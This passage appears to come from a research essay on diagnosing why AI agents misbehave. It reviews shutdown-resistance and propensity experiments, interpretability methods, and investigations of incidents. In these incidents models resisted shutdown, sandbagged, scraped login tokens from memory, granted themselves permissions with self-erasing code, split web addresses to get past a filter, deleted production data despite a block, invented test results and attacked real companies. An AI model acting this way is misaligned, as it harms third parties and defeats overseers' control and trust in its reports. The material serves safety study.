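DeepMind's test is much stricter than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage. A model that looked at a file before complying would fail DeepMind's test, so the 7% doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged 93% of shutdowns.

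The last row is the best evidence against a survival drive. A survival drive would still have given a model a reason to resist after it finished the maths, while a drive only to finish would not. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of this version and all 500 of each version with the precedence instruction.

The threat to wipe the model is a weaker test than it looks, because the researchers added it after the precedence instruction had already brought compliance to 100%. A strong instruction could hide a mild wish to survive, just as the misleading pitch hid the effect of the country in the fundraising case. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would have made an effect easier to detect.

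The precedence instruction told the model which instruction took priority, but it also made clear that the model should keep requesting problems. The researchers added this second part because Gemini sometimes stopped issuing commands, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from explaining how to comply.

Clarifying the instructions had a similar effect when Singh and colleagues examined why models deliberately did badly on a maths test. A document in the test said that a score above 50% would lead to "unlearning" instead of deployment. This looks like a test of self-preservation, but R1's reasoning was full of confusion about whether the user wanted it to fail. When the researchers made clear that the user did not want this, deliberate failure dropped from 60.5% of runs to 4.2% in R1 and from 31.6% to zero in o3.

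Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, with less success. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of runs despite an instruction to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". OpenAI's models often kept resisting even when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Rajamanoharan and Nanda confirmed in their own setup that Palisade's prompts worked less well than theirs. They see this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to wording. But Palisade's strongest prompt states the priority clearly, so ambiguity probably isn't the whole explanation. The results would also fit a strong tendency to finish the task.

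One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that an obedient model may still have reasoned that staying on would help it reach its goal, and that the instruction may have outweighed that reasoning. The commenter added that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful step a model might find useful. One of the researchers replied that a goal the model takes from its current prompt is much easier to control than one it carries from task to task, and that the experiments gave little evidence of the second kind. The commenter thought this distinction mattered less, because staying on is useful for almost any goal a prompt could supply.

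Palisade replied that it had never claimed to have found a survival drive, and that both groups agreed that a drive to complete tasks explained much of the behaviour. A Palisade researcher added that the DeepMind instruction hadn't eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested. The researcher also argued that people can always find a prompt that removes a given behaviour, so it matters how long they searched for one that produces it. Palisade had seen shutdown resistance in roughly the second setup it tried, but readers could not have known this.

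### Scenarios tuned until a model misbehaves

The length of the search matters because of a problem that *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) calls circular analysis. Suppose researchers threaten a model with replacement and it behaves well. They reword the scenario until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat, and the misbehaviour becomes rarer. This doesn't show that the model was protecting itself. The researchers chose that wording because it produced misbehaviour with the threat in place, so almost any change to the scenario might have made misbehaviour rarer.

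Part of the problem is luck. Suppose the researchers try 20 wordings, run each 20 times, and the true rate of misbehaviour is 5% for all of them. There is about a 79% chance that at least one wording will produce three or more cases, an apparent rate of at least 15%. If the researchers pick that wording and remove the threat, they should expect about one case in the next 20 runs. The rate would seem to have fallen by two-thirds, even though the threat had no effect.

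Rerunning the chosen wording unchanged would expose this error. It wouldn't help if the wording really does produce misbehaviour, but only in that exact combination with the threat. Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had to tune their own scenarios because the first versions typically produced no misbehaviour. They judged each revision on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models to avoid favouring versions with a threat. They acknowledge that the resulting scenarios are still unusually likely to provoke misbehaviour and may be a poor guide to ordinary use.

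An investigator with an incomplete log can adjust a reconstruction until the agent deletes the database again, although nobody tuned the real incident to produce that result. The reconstruction may then contain a cause that wasn't present in the original run.

### Measuring twelve factors at once

*Propensity Inference*, published in April 2026, tested 23 models in 11 scenarios and collected 628,653 samples. In one scenario, an assistant could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using it. In another, it could fail to send an email its user had requested. The researchers varied 12 factors independently and at random, so they could estimate each factor's effect while the others also varied.

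The researchers classed six factors as strategic because these should matter to an AI pursuing a goal. Examples are a conflict between its goal and the company's, a threat to replace it, and human review of its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour or to consult people. They describe this division as a judgement call.

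They then fitted a logistic model:

P(misbehaviour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)))

Here b sets the starting level for a given model and scenario, and each c is the effect of one factor's current setting. The odds of misbehaviour, meaning its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, are exp(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂). Each factor therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. If a goal conflict multiplies them by 1.5, a 2% rate becomes about 3% and a 50% rate becomes 60%. The researchers prefer this scale because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%.

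To compare the two groups of factors, they measured how much each improved the model's predictions:

strategic share = (A − B + C) / 2C

Suppose the strategic factors alone give an improvement of 60, the non-strategic factors alone give 50, and all 12 factors together give 100. The strategic factors contribute 60 on their own and 50 when added to the non-strategic factors, so their average contribution is 55, or 55% of the total. This is the Shapley value, which Shah used to divide responsibility among an agent's steps, applied here to two groups of factors.

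The strategic share was slightly over half on average, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. UK AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, notes that choosing different factors could have changed the split. The effects of individual factors are therefore more informative. The largest effects came from giving the AI a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it to avoid actions that people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflicts, though this varied a lot between models. The newest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

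One factor, whether the misbehaviour could achieve its apparent purpose, varied between runs and comes close to a direct test of goal-directedness. For example, withholding an email would be pointless if the user was due to meet the recipient later that day. An AI that misbehaved to get a result should have stopped when it couldn't get that result, but this factor had only a small effect. The researchers see this as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences, but they warn that the clues were subtle and the models may have missed them.

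A large effect doesn't identify a motive either. Goal conflict had an especially large effect on Claude 4.5 models in the scenario with the unsent email, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found the models had often asked the user for clarification before sending it. The conflict may simply have made checking seem sensible. UK AISI concludes in its summary that misbehaviour in earlier demonstrations was partly a sign of genuine misalignment. The paper's more cautious reading, that the results don't provide direct evidence on that question, seems better.

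The logistic model also has no term for combinations of factors, so each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the others. That would have fit the fundraising case poorly. Moving the company to Sweden divided the odds of a warning by about 1.3 in the original setting and by about 7.6 once the other concerns were removed. The model would have given a single figure between the two, without showing why they differ.

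### Models that notice the test

An agent may behave differently if it suspects the situation is staged. Singh and colleagues distinguish noticing that a setting is artificial from working out what it is meant to measure. An agent that only notices the setting is artificial has no obvious way to game the result. This may be why Kimi K2.5 warned investors about equally often whether or not it mentioned a test. But that comparison covers only suspicions the model wrote down.

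Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini often treated the shutdown warning as part of a puzzle. In runs where it failed to comply, it considered whether the warning was the real challenge 33% of the time when it had no shutdown instruction and 89% of the time when it was told to allow shutdown. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* also mentions Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular kind of misbehaviour and then deliberately misbehaved.

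Changing the situation can also change how much it looks like a test, which makes counterfactual tests harder to interpret. In *Propensity Inference*, a goal conflict made Claude 4.5 models more likely to write that they were being tested, in some cases doubling the odds. If misbehaviour rises when researchers add a conflict, they can't be sure whether the models were responding to the conflict or to the impression that it was staged.

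Investigators of real incidents have an advantage because they can start from the original prefix and make small changes. Replacing the name "orders_old" with "orders_live" is unlikely to make an agent suspicious, but adding three paragraphs about a plan to replace the agent might. Investigators can check for this side effect by adding an irrelevant passage of the same length and seeing whether it also changes the deletion rate.

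### Judging an explanation by its predictions

Researchers can check an explanation of a model's behaviour against a known cause only when they planted the cause themselves. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) propose judging an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. In August 2026 they released CHIVE, a system developed at Anthropic that runs such tests automatically.

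CHIVE samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. Another AI model looks for unexpected behaviour and proposes causes. It then makes 5 to 15 changes to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one. A separate model judges how well the results support the explanation. An investigation costs about $1 to $2.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that began "randomNum(max, min)". It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns 2 to 11. The names "max" and "min" suggest a different range from the one the code produces. Gemma made the error in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, and in 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the two inputs "a" and "b".

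In another case, closer to an agent's mistake, a model invented a file name for a command instead of pointing out that the user hadn't supplied a file. It did this because the system prompt told it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model flagged the missing file. An investigator who found an invented path in a destructive command might blame recklessness when the agent's instructions had not allowed it to ask for the path.

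Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of changes rather than on CHIVE's written explanations, because many of the explanations probably leave out causes or get them partly wrong. For their evaluation, they count a change as having an effect if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moved it by 15 or less. They also use AI judges to discard changes that altered several things at once and cases where the behaviour shifted for no apparent reason.

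These rules produce clear test cases, but they limit the evaluation to common behaviour with a strong, separable cause. An investigator may face a destructive action that is rare and has several weak causes. If an agent deletes a database in 1% of runs, 30 samples will contain no deletions about 74% of the time, and a 1% rate couldn't fall by 50 percentage points.

An investigator of a single incident can test a written explanation by giving it to a colleague who has read the log but hasn't seen the experiments, and asking the colleague to predict the result of each change. If these predictions are no better than those of someone with only the log, the explanation has added nothing. "The agent was careless" would probably fail this test, because it doesn't specify which changes should matter. "The agent deletes databases whose names suggest they are old, unless it sees live connections" leads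 to predictions that the experiments could disprove.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect the models' own behaviour. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which predicted their behaviour from the transcript alone. But a different model trained on the same data did just as well, so there was no sign that a model had special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

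They then tested whether tools that read a model's activations would help. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of changes no better with any of three such tools than with the transcript alone. The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When a change affected behaviour, one tool's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

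Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing developers' claims about what a model believed during an incident by changing the prompt or the model's activations. They give the example of a report that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the permissions had it thought doing so was illegitimate, and reading its activations doesn't establish that. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to design a change that isolates what the model believed.

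## Reading the model's internal activity

Logs almost never include the activations an investigator would need to read or change, but anyone who has the model can often recompute them from the text of the run. Sampling is the only random step in producing the text, so running the complete text through the same weights reproduces the activations, apart from the small rounding differences that also affect reruns.

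This is a big advantage when a deletion is too rare to reproduce by rerunning the agent, because running the model over the log once recomputes the activations that preceded the deletion.

Rounding can still matter when a decision is close. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number, but the result depended on small details of the prompt and the arithmetic, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface.

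### What recomputing requires

A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the effect of a gap in the log depends on where the gap is.

| Missing from the log | What an investigator can recompute |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing exactly, because it comes first and affects everything after it |
| Reasoning just before the deletion | Activations up to the gap, but not those at the deletion itself |
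| Summary written during compaction | Activations before compaction, but not after it |
| Exact model version | Only how a different model reads the same text |

If an investigator fills a gap in the log with a guess, the activations will show how the model processes that guess. If the gap is left unfilled, a model given a delete command without the reasoning that led to it may represent the command as reckless, even if the original reasoning contained a sensible justification.

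Only the developer of a closed model can read its internal activity. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic would have needed to get the full text of the session from Cursor or Crane once its own copy had expired.

### Probes

Let h be the list of activations for one token at one of the model's layers. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. Researchers often build one by taking activations from prompts that involve a concept and from matched prompts that don't, and subtracting the averages:

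v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

They then score a new activation by how closely it points in the direction v. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a safety report published with the models, gives an example pair of prompts. One says the assistant is writing code, and the other adds that someone will grade the code.

Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of Mythos 5's post-training. A probe for violated instructions flagged a run in which the model had been told to search a knowledge base exhaustively. The model searched once, declared that there were no relevant papers, and stopped. The probe detected the violation but not its cause. A second tool, which describes activations in words, produced the phrase "token budget exhaustion", although a counter in the model's input showed 2.43 million tokens left.

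Anthropic suggests that the model stopped partly because of a mistaken association with a nearly exhausted budget. If so, the model had a false belief even though the correct information was available to it. But Anthropic does not describe testing whether the model would keep searching if the counter were more prominent.

A probe can also detect something other than what its name suggests. In the same monitoring, a probe for "feeling bored" flagged a coding agent that had copied the reference solution from a project's history. The probe was useful for finding the run, but its result doesn't show that the agent copied the solution because it was bored.

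### Sparse features

A probe looks for a concept that researchers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them:

h ≈ b + Σ_i a_i d_i

Here b is a constant, d_i is a learned direction called a feature, and a_i is how active that feature is. Training pushes most of the a_i to zero. Researchers then label each feature with their interpretation of the texts that activate it most and the words it makes the model more likely to write.

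Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview applies these features to a coding session. A user asked the model to fix a bug and push a signed commit, but the model lacked the login it needed to sign. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for tokens, read the login code, and tried to extract tokens from the memory of the program supervising it.

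A feature for security risks and data leaks became active when the model first inspected the running program and grew stronger during the memory scan. Features for trying again after a failure and for changing approach were also active. Anthropic speculates that the drive to complete the user's task outweighed the model's assessment of the risk. It found evidence that the model knew its actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary, but no clear evidence that the model knew they were wrong.

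### Steering

An active feature may have nothing to do with the next action. Steering tests this by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. Anthropic steered the session above with a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" and resampled the model's continuations.

| Steering | Typical effect |
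|---|---|
| Feature weakened | The model doesn't consider searching memory and works on the task by ordinary means |
| None | The model searches for the login |
| Feature strengthened | The model stops, flags the task as unsafe and refuses |

Strengthening the feature and weakening it both made the login search rarer, for different reasons. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the bad action more common, and stronger steering led to refusals. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky idea and its bad connotations, so a small increase introduces the idea while a large one triggers refusal. Finding this feature active before a deletion therefore wouldn't show whether it was making the deletion more or less likely.

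Anthropic also used steering to study destructive actions more generally. It collected real cases from its employees' coding sessions, such as the model deleting files nobody had asked it to delete, or changing a production database in response to a diagnostic question. It cut each transcript just before the action and resampled the model's response from there. When the model reasoned before acting, it was less likely to do damage.

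Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model reason less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. Anthropic then compared the steps before destructive commands in unsteered runs with those in similar transcripts where the model stopped to think. Before the destructive commands, the positive emotion directions were more active, and the directions for negative emotions and careful traits were less active.

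This is some of the best internal evidence on destructive actions, because the steering results and the comparison with harmless runs agree. It fits carelessness better than intent to cause damage, since an agent that wanted the damage would have little reason to stop after thinking about the risk. But the results are averages over many cases from an earlier version of the model, so they don't show that a particular agent deleted a database because it was too relaxed.

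Training may also have rewarded some of these actions and made them habits. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with the raw model it was trained from, using transcripts cut just before a bad action. After post-training, the model cheated on tasks and exceeded instructions more often, but took destructive actions modestly less often. Anthropic had trouble tracing these changes to particular features. Searching the training data for key phrases or commands sometimes worked better, because it found examples that had reinforced closely related behaviour.

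### Models that describe activations

Newer tools use a language model to turn activations into text. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles, which answer a researcher's questions about an activation. The oracles are trained on examples where the answer is known, for instance because a system prompt supplied it.

Oracles are vulnerable to leading questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several and found that rewording a question could move the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one about a response on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

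Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, need no question. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text, and a reconstructor tries to recover h from the text alone. The researchers train both parts to make the recovered version, ĥ, as close to h as possible, and measure success as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect recovery scores 1. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this score rewards a description for being true, only for helping the reconstructor.

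In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, which could look like deliberate misreporting. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive.

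They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool call and contributed more to the answer than the tool's result did. This confirms where the answer came from, but it is weaker evidence that the model did not intend to mislead. That conclusion still depends largely on where the references to deception appeared.

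The reconstructor also allows a direct causal test. In the odd-number experiment, the researchers edited a description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. They used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, then steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than when steered in a random direction, which is good evidence that the description had captured something the model was using.

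### Destructive and deceptive actions in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has used these tools on many transcripts that its monitoring had flagged. Further cases appear in its 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July) and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September).

| Model and action | What the transcript contained | What the internal evidence added | Support for the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
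| Mythos Preview gave itself extra permissions through a settings file | It called the idea "sneaky" and made the code erase itself, supposedly to keep file comparisons clean | Features for manipulation and concealment; the description "cleanup to avoid detection" | Features and descriptions agreed |
| Mythos Preview used an answer it had been told not to look up | It widened its margin of error to look "tight but not implausibly tight" | No worrying features during the search that exposed the answer; features for cheating afterwards | Features, descriptions and written reasoning agreed |
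| Mythos Preview worked around a block on a dangerous setting | It agreed that the block was right, then planned a workaround | Features for evasion, but descriptions of the workaround as legitimate | Anthropic considered the two compatible |
| Mythos 5 broke a rule against internet access | It wrote that it was checking whether the network was reachable | Descriptions of a trick to get past a filter | The command split the web address into pieces |
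| Opus 5 deleted rows from a production table despite a block | It considered returning the job to the user, then used a workaround | A description of the user as having approved | Human review |
| Mythos 5.1 reported test results | It claimed to have run a simulation | Descriptions of the results as invented | The session had no tool for running code |

The internal evidence adds little in the internet case, because the command alone is good evidence of an attempt to get past the filter. It splits "https" into fragments, which is hard to explain any other way.

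Reading internal activity adds more in the case of the leaked answer, because it helps separate an accident from what followed. The model's search was too broad and returned the forbidden answer, but no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search. This would normally be weak evidence of an accident, since sparse features can miss a concept entirely. Anthropic found no such features for awareness of graders in Mythos 5, although two other methods detected that awareness. But here, features for cheating became active a few steps later in the same run, so the tool could evidently detect something of the kind.

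The code that erased itself is harder to judge because the model gave a plausible innocent reason, and the claim that it wanted to avoid detection depends on labels and generated descriptions. Investigators could test the stated reason by telling the agent that nobody will compare the files. If it still erased the code just as often, keeping the comparisons clean was probably not the main reason.

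Most of these transcripts came from early versions of the models, so they may not represent the released ones. For example, Anthropic never saw the cover-up behaviour in the final Mythos Preview. It also doesn't regard the patterns it found in Mythos 5.1 as signs of significant misalignment.

### How often the readings are wrong

Anthropic publicly announced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The system card for Mythos 5 is more cautious. It warns that the tool can hallucinate, and that a description indicates only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* takes a similar view and argues that even repeated themes need independent validation before they become audit findings.

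Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured errors by checking the descriptions' claims about the input text. A substantial share of these claims were false, and more training didn't reduce that share. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the tool's output included a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These checks cover only claims about the text, because there are no known correct answers for what the model was thinking.

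The closest thing to an error rate for detecting a hidden belief comes from tests of whether a model suspects that it is being evaluated. Researchers used a tool to read the model's internal activity at 50 random tokens in each of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and found signs of suspicion in two. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. In a blackmail test, however, the tool detected suspicion less often than the model openly wrote about it, so it can miss a thought that is visible in the transcript. The misses apparently occurred because most of the sampled tokens were far from the relevant passage.

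Reading descriptions of more tokens catches more but also produces more false alarms. Suppose each description has a 1% chance of wrongly mentioning user approval, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such mention is about 39% in 50 descriptions and 95% in 300, so an investigator who searches a long transcript for a sign of approval will probably find one. Each description also takes about 500 tokens to write, and the researchers consider the method impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens of transcript.

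The usual way of choosing transcripts makes this worse. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic flagged runs in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set, so about one ordinary run in 100 would be flagged for each feature. Anthropic removed cases where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, then had people review the worst. For Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, it had an AI investigator use the autoencoder to look for mismatches between the model's words and its internal activity, mostly in runs already flagged as concerning. Interpreting a mismatch also requires knowing how often the same search finds one in innocent runs.

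Different methods can also give different results. Anthropic used probes, autoencoder descriptions and follow-up questions to measure Mythos 5's suspicion that it was being tested, and the three measures were only weakly correlated. Anthropic suggests that each method may capture a different aspect of suspicion, or that the measurements may be noisy or flawed.

The tools have worked better for finding a motive that researchers planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. AI auditors with an autoencoder could identify the hidden motive without access to the training data, while sparse features didn't reliably help. An autoencoder trained on a later layer of the same model revealed some of the habits the motive produced, but not the motive itself. The motive also shaped the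 model's answers to many kinds of question, so it should be easier to find than the reason for a single deletion.

### A mistaken belief or a disregarded rule

None of these tools can yet reliably distinguish an agent that wrongly believed it had permission from one that knew it didn't. In the Opus 5 deletion, for example, the descriptions of the model just before it used its workaround suggested that it believed the user had already approved. If those descriptions are literally correct, the model held a false belief, and a clear statement from the user might have prevented the deletion.

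The description also fits a model that was inclined to go ahead and came to represent approval as a justification. The tool may also have got the detail wrong. The model had just considered returning the job to the user, so the user's approval was a natural theme at that point. A tool that captures themes better than details could easily turn "the user has to approve" into "the user has approved", and the question here is which of the two the model represented.

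The system card for Mythos 5.1 lists "Representing user approval that was never given" and "Awareness of wrongdoing" as separate patterns. An AI model sorted the findings into these groups and people reviewed them, so the grouping shows that the descriptions differ without establishing that the agents' beliefs did, which is what an investigator needs to know.

A proper test would start with runs where the answer is known. Researchers could write prefixes in which the user approves a deletion, forbids it or doesn't mention it, and check whether the descriptions match. They could then take a case like the one in Opus 5, change "approved" to "not approved" in the description, and steer the model with the difference between the two versions. If the deletions stopped, the model's belief that it had approval probably helped cause them. They would also need to steer with an unrelated warning of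 the same strength, because the experiments with the "unsafe and risky code" feature show that a model can stop simply because the task seems dangerous.

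## Two investigations of real incidents

Two investigations of real incidents in 2026 also centered on whether an agent held a mistaken belief or disregarded a rule. In one, Anthropic studied its own Claude models, which it could rerun at will. In the other, three outside researchers studied OpenAI's agents. They had more than a thousand full transcripts but no access to the main model.

### Anthropic's first diagnosis and its revision

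On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. In these tests, called capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access on.

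Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reported that Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations. It attributed this mainly to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. The main evidence for this belief was Claude's written reasoning, in which it regularly called the real internet a simulation. The paper judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is also called a scaffold).

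On September 9 Anthropic changed its diagnosis to biased reasoning, in which Claude interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

| Model | What it did | Reading in July | Reading in September |
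|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and deleted a user account | Knew that the target was real and carried on | Thought it had permission but didn't check |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Convinced itself that it was in a simulation | Explained away the evidence and disregarded the risk |
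| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped | Stopped on realising that the target was real | May have stopped by luck |

The revision changed which model looked worst. In the July account, Opus 4.7 was the only model that had knowingly continued against a real system, and the research model was the only one that had stopped. By September, Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5.

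### How Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence

Anthropic showed each command result from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results probably real. In its reasoning during the original run, the agent clearly treated new evidence as real only three times, or about 1%. It attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address whether it was real in the other 27%.

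This comparison probably overstates the bias. The copies had to answer the question, while the original agent was busy with its task. They also hadn't read the prompt, which ruled out internet access, and an agent that trusts its prompt should need more evidence than one that has never seen it.

But the evidence should also have accumulated. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the internet is real, and each sign of a real system is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent signs would raise the odds to about 59 to 1. The actual signs weren't independent, since a very good simulation would produce all of them. Still, an agent that attributes every sign to a very good simulation can never find out that it is wrong. Showing the copies the original prompt along with each result would help separate trust in the prompt from bias.

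Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the agent whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the agent committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and close to zero after the first compaction, and it was still close to zero when the agent published the malicious software. After the second compaction, it rose to about 40%. The changes after each compaction suggest that the answers depended partly on what the latest summary contained.

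The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary replies and in 27% when told its answer was a private note. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%. Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of a belief. The model may also have had no stable belief and produced a new estimate each time.

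### What changed Mythos 5's behaviour

The reruns that most undermined the July diagnosis changed the evidence the agent saw. Anthropic edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, then let the model continue for five turns.

| Evidence added | Wrote that the target might be real | Acted outside the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 11% | About 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | About 45% |
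| Signs of a simulation | Almost never | About 45% |

If the agent attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, the attack should have become rarer when it started to doubt that belief, but it didn't. However, "might be real" covers anything from slight doubt to near certainty, so the agent's doubts may have grown less than the table suggests.

In another, much less ambiguous edit, Anthropic added a line stating that the agent had reached a live machine on the public internet, not a replica. With that line added, the agent never continued by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

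Mythos 5 therefore did respond to the target being real, but only when the transcript left almost no doubt that it was. A careful agent that had made an honest mistake would have stopped at a much lower level of risk, and an agent that wanted to harm real systems would have had no reason to stop. The pattern best fits an agent that gave the risk little weight while it could still treat it as hypothetical.

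A reminder about the limits of the task also worked, but its effect weakened within a few turns. In reruns from points near harmful actions, Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the message came last in its prefix, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed, and in 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects that the agent's own recent activity makes it keep going, and calls this a momentum effect.

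This effect makes it harder to claim that an agent defied a rule, because a rule can apparently lose much of its influence within a few steps even while it is still in the prefix. The original prompt also didn't limit where Claude could search, so unclear instructions were part of the cause.

Anthropic's evidence from the agent's activations supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. In its reasoning for 234 actions, the agent explicitly called its environment simulated. For 44 of these actions (19%), a natural language autoencoder described something as real. Anthropic also used the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. The lens detected words of doubt such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched set.

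Anthropic considers these results inconclusive. The agent was reading web pages and command output from real systems at the time, so some descriptions may have reflected that material rather than an unspoken belief.

### A decision to stop that rarely recurred

In July, Anthropic gave the research model credit for stopping when it recognised a real company. In September, Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions at a time, and the model backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns.

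The model might still have stopped later in the other 94.5%. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and 94% within 500. But a model that has decided to continue once may be more likely to do so again, in which case it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Recognising the company did matter. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, the model never backed off. Anthropic also inserted text at the start of the model's reasoning. The model backed off in every rerun when the text stated that the target was real, in none when it stated that the internet was simulated, and in 14% when it was neutral. Inserting any text at all may therefore have had some effect, but far too little to explain a rise to 100%.

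Anthropic also tested whether the model would take a harmless way out, by adding an instruction that let it end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In reruns from the point where its original target shut down, the model always took this option within four turns. In reruns from a later point, where it was debating whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns 40% of the time. This is good evidence that the model was trying to finish its assignment rather than cause damage for its own sake.

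A fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered in August, gives similar evidence without a rerun. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but another configuration error prevented it from doing so. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and between attempts it attacked an outside organisation's system. These repeated attempts to quit make it unlikely that the agent wanted to attack outsiders.

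The research model's answers were a poor guide to its behaviour. Anthropic asked whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 replies, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it did. Someone who read only the answers would have concluded that the model had a firm rule against attacking real systems.

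Anthropic also described to the model how it had accepted evidence for a simulation and explained away evidence against one, then asked whether this was biased. The model agreed at least in part every time, but this is weak evidence because the question strongly suggested the answer. Separate copies of the model provided better evidence. They judged 66% of the observations from the model's main period of deliberation to be signs of a real system, while the original reasoning had classed only 31% that way.

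### An untested belief about permission

Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real website with real users, but it carried on. It likely did so either because it did not care that the company was real or because it thought the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic added different information to the transcript to tell these explanations apart.

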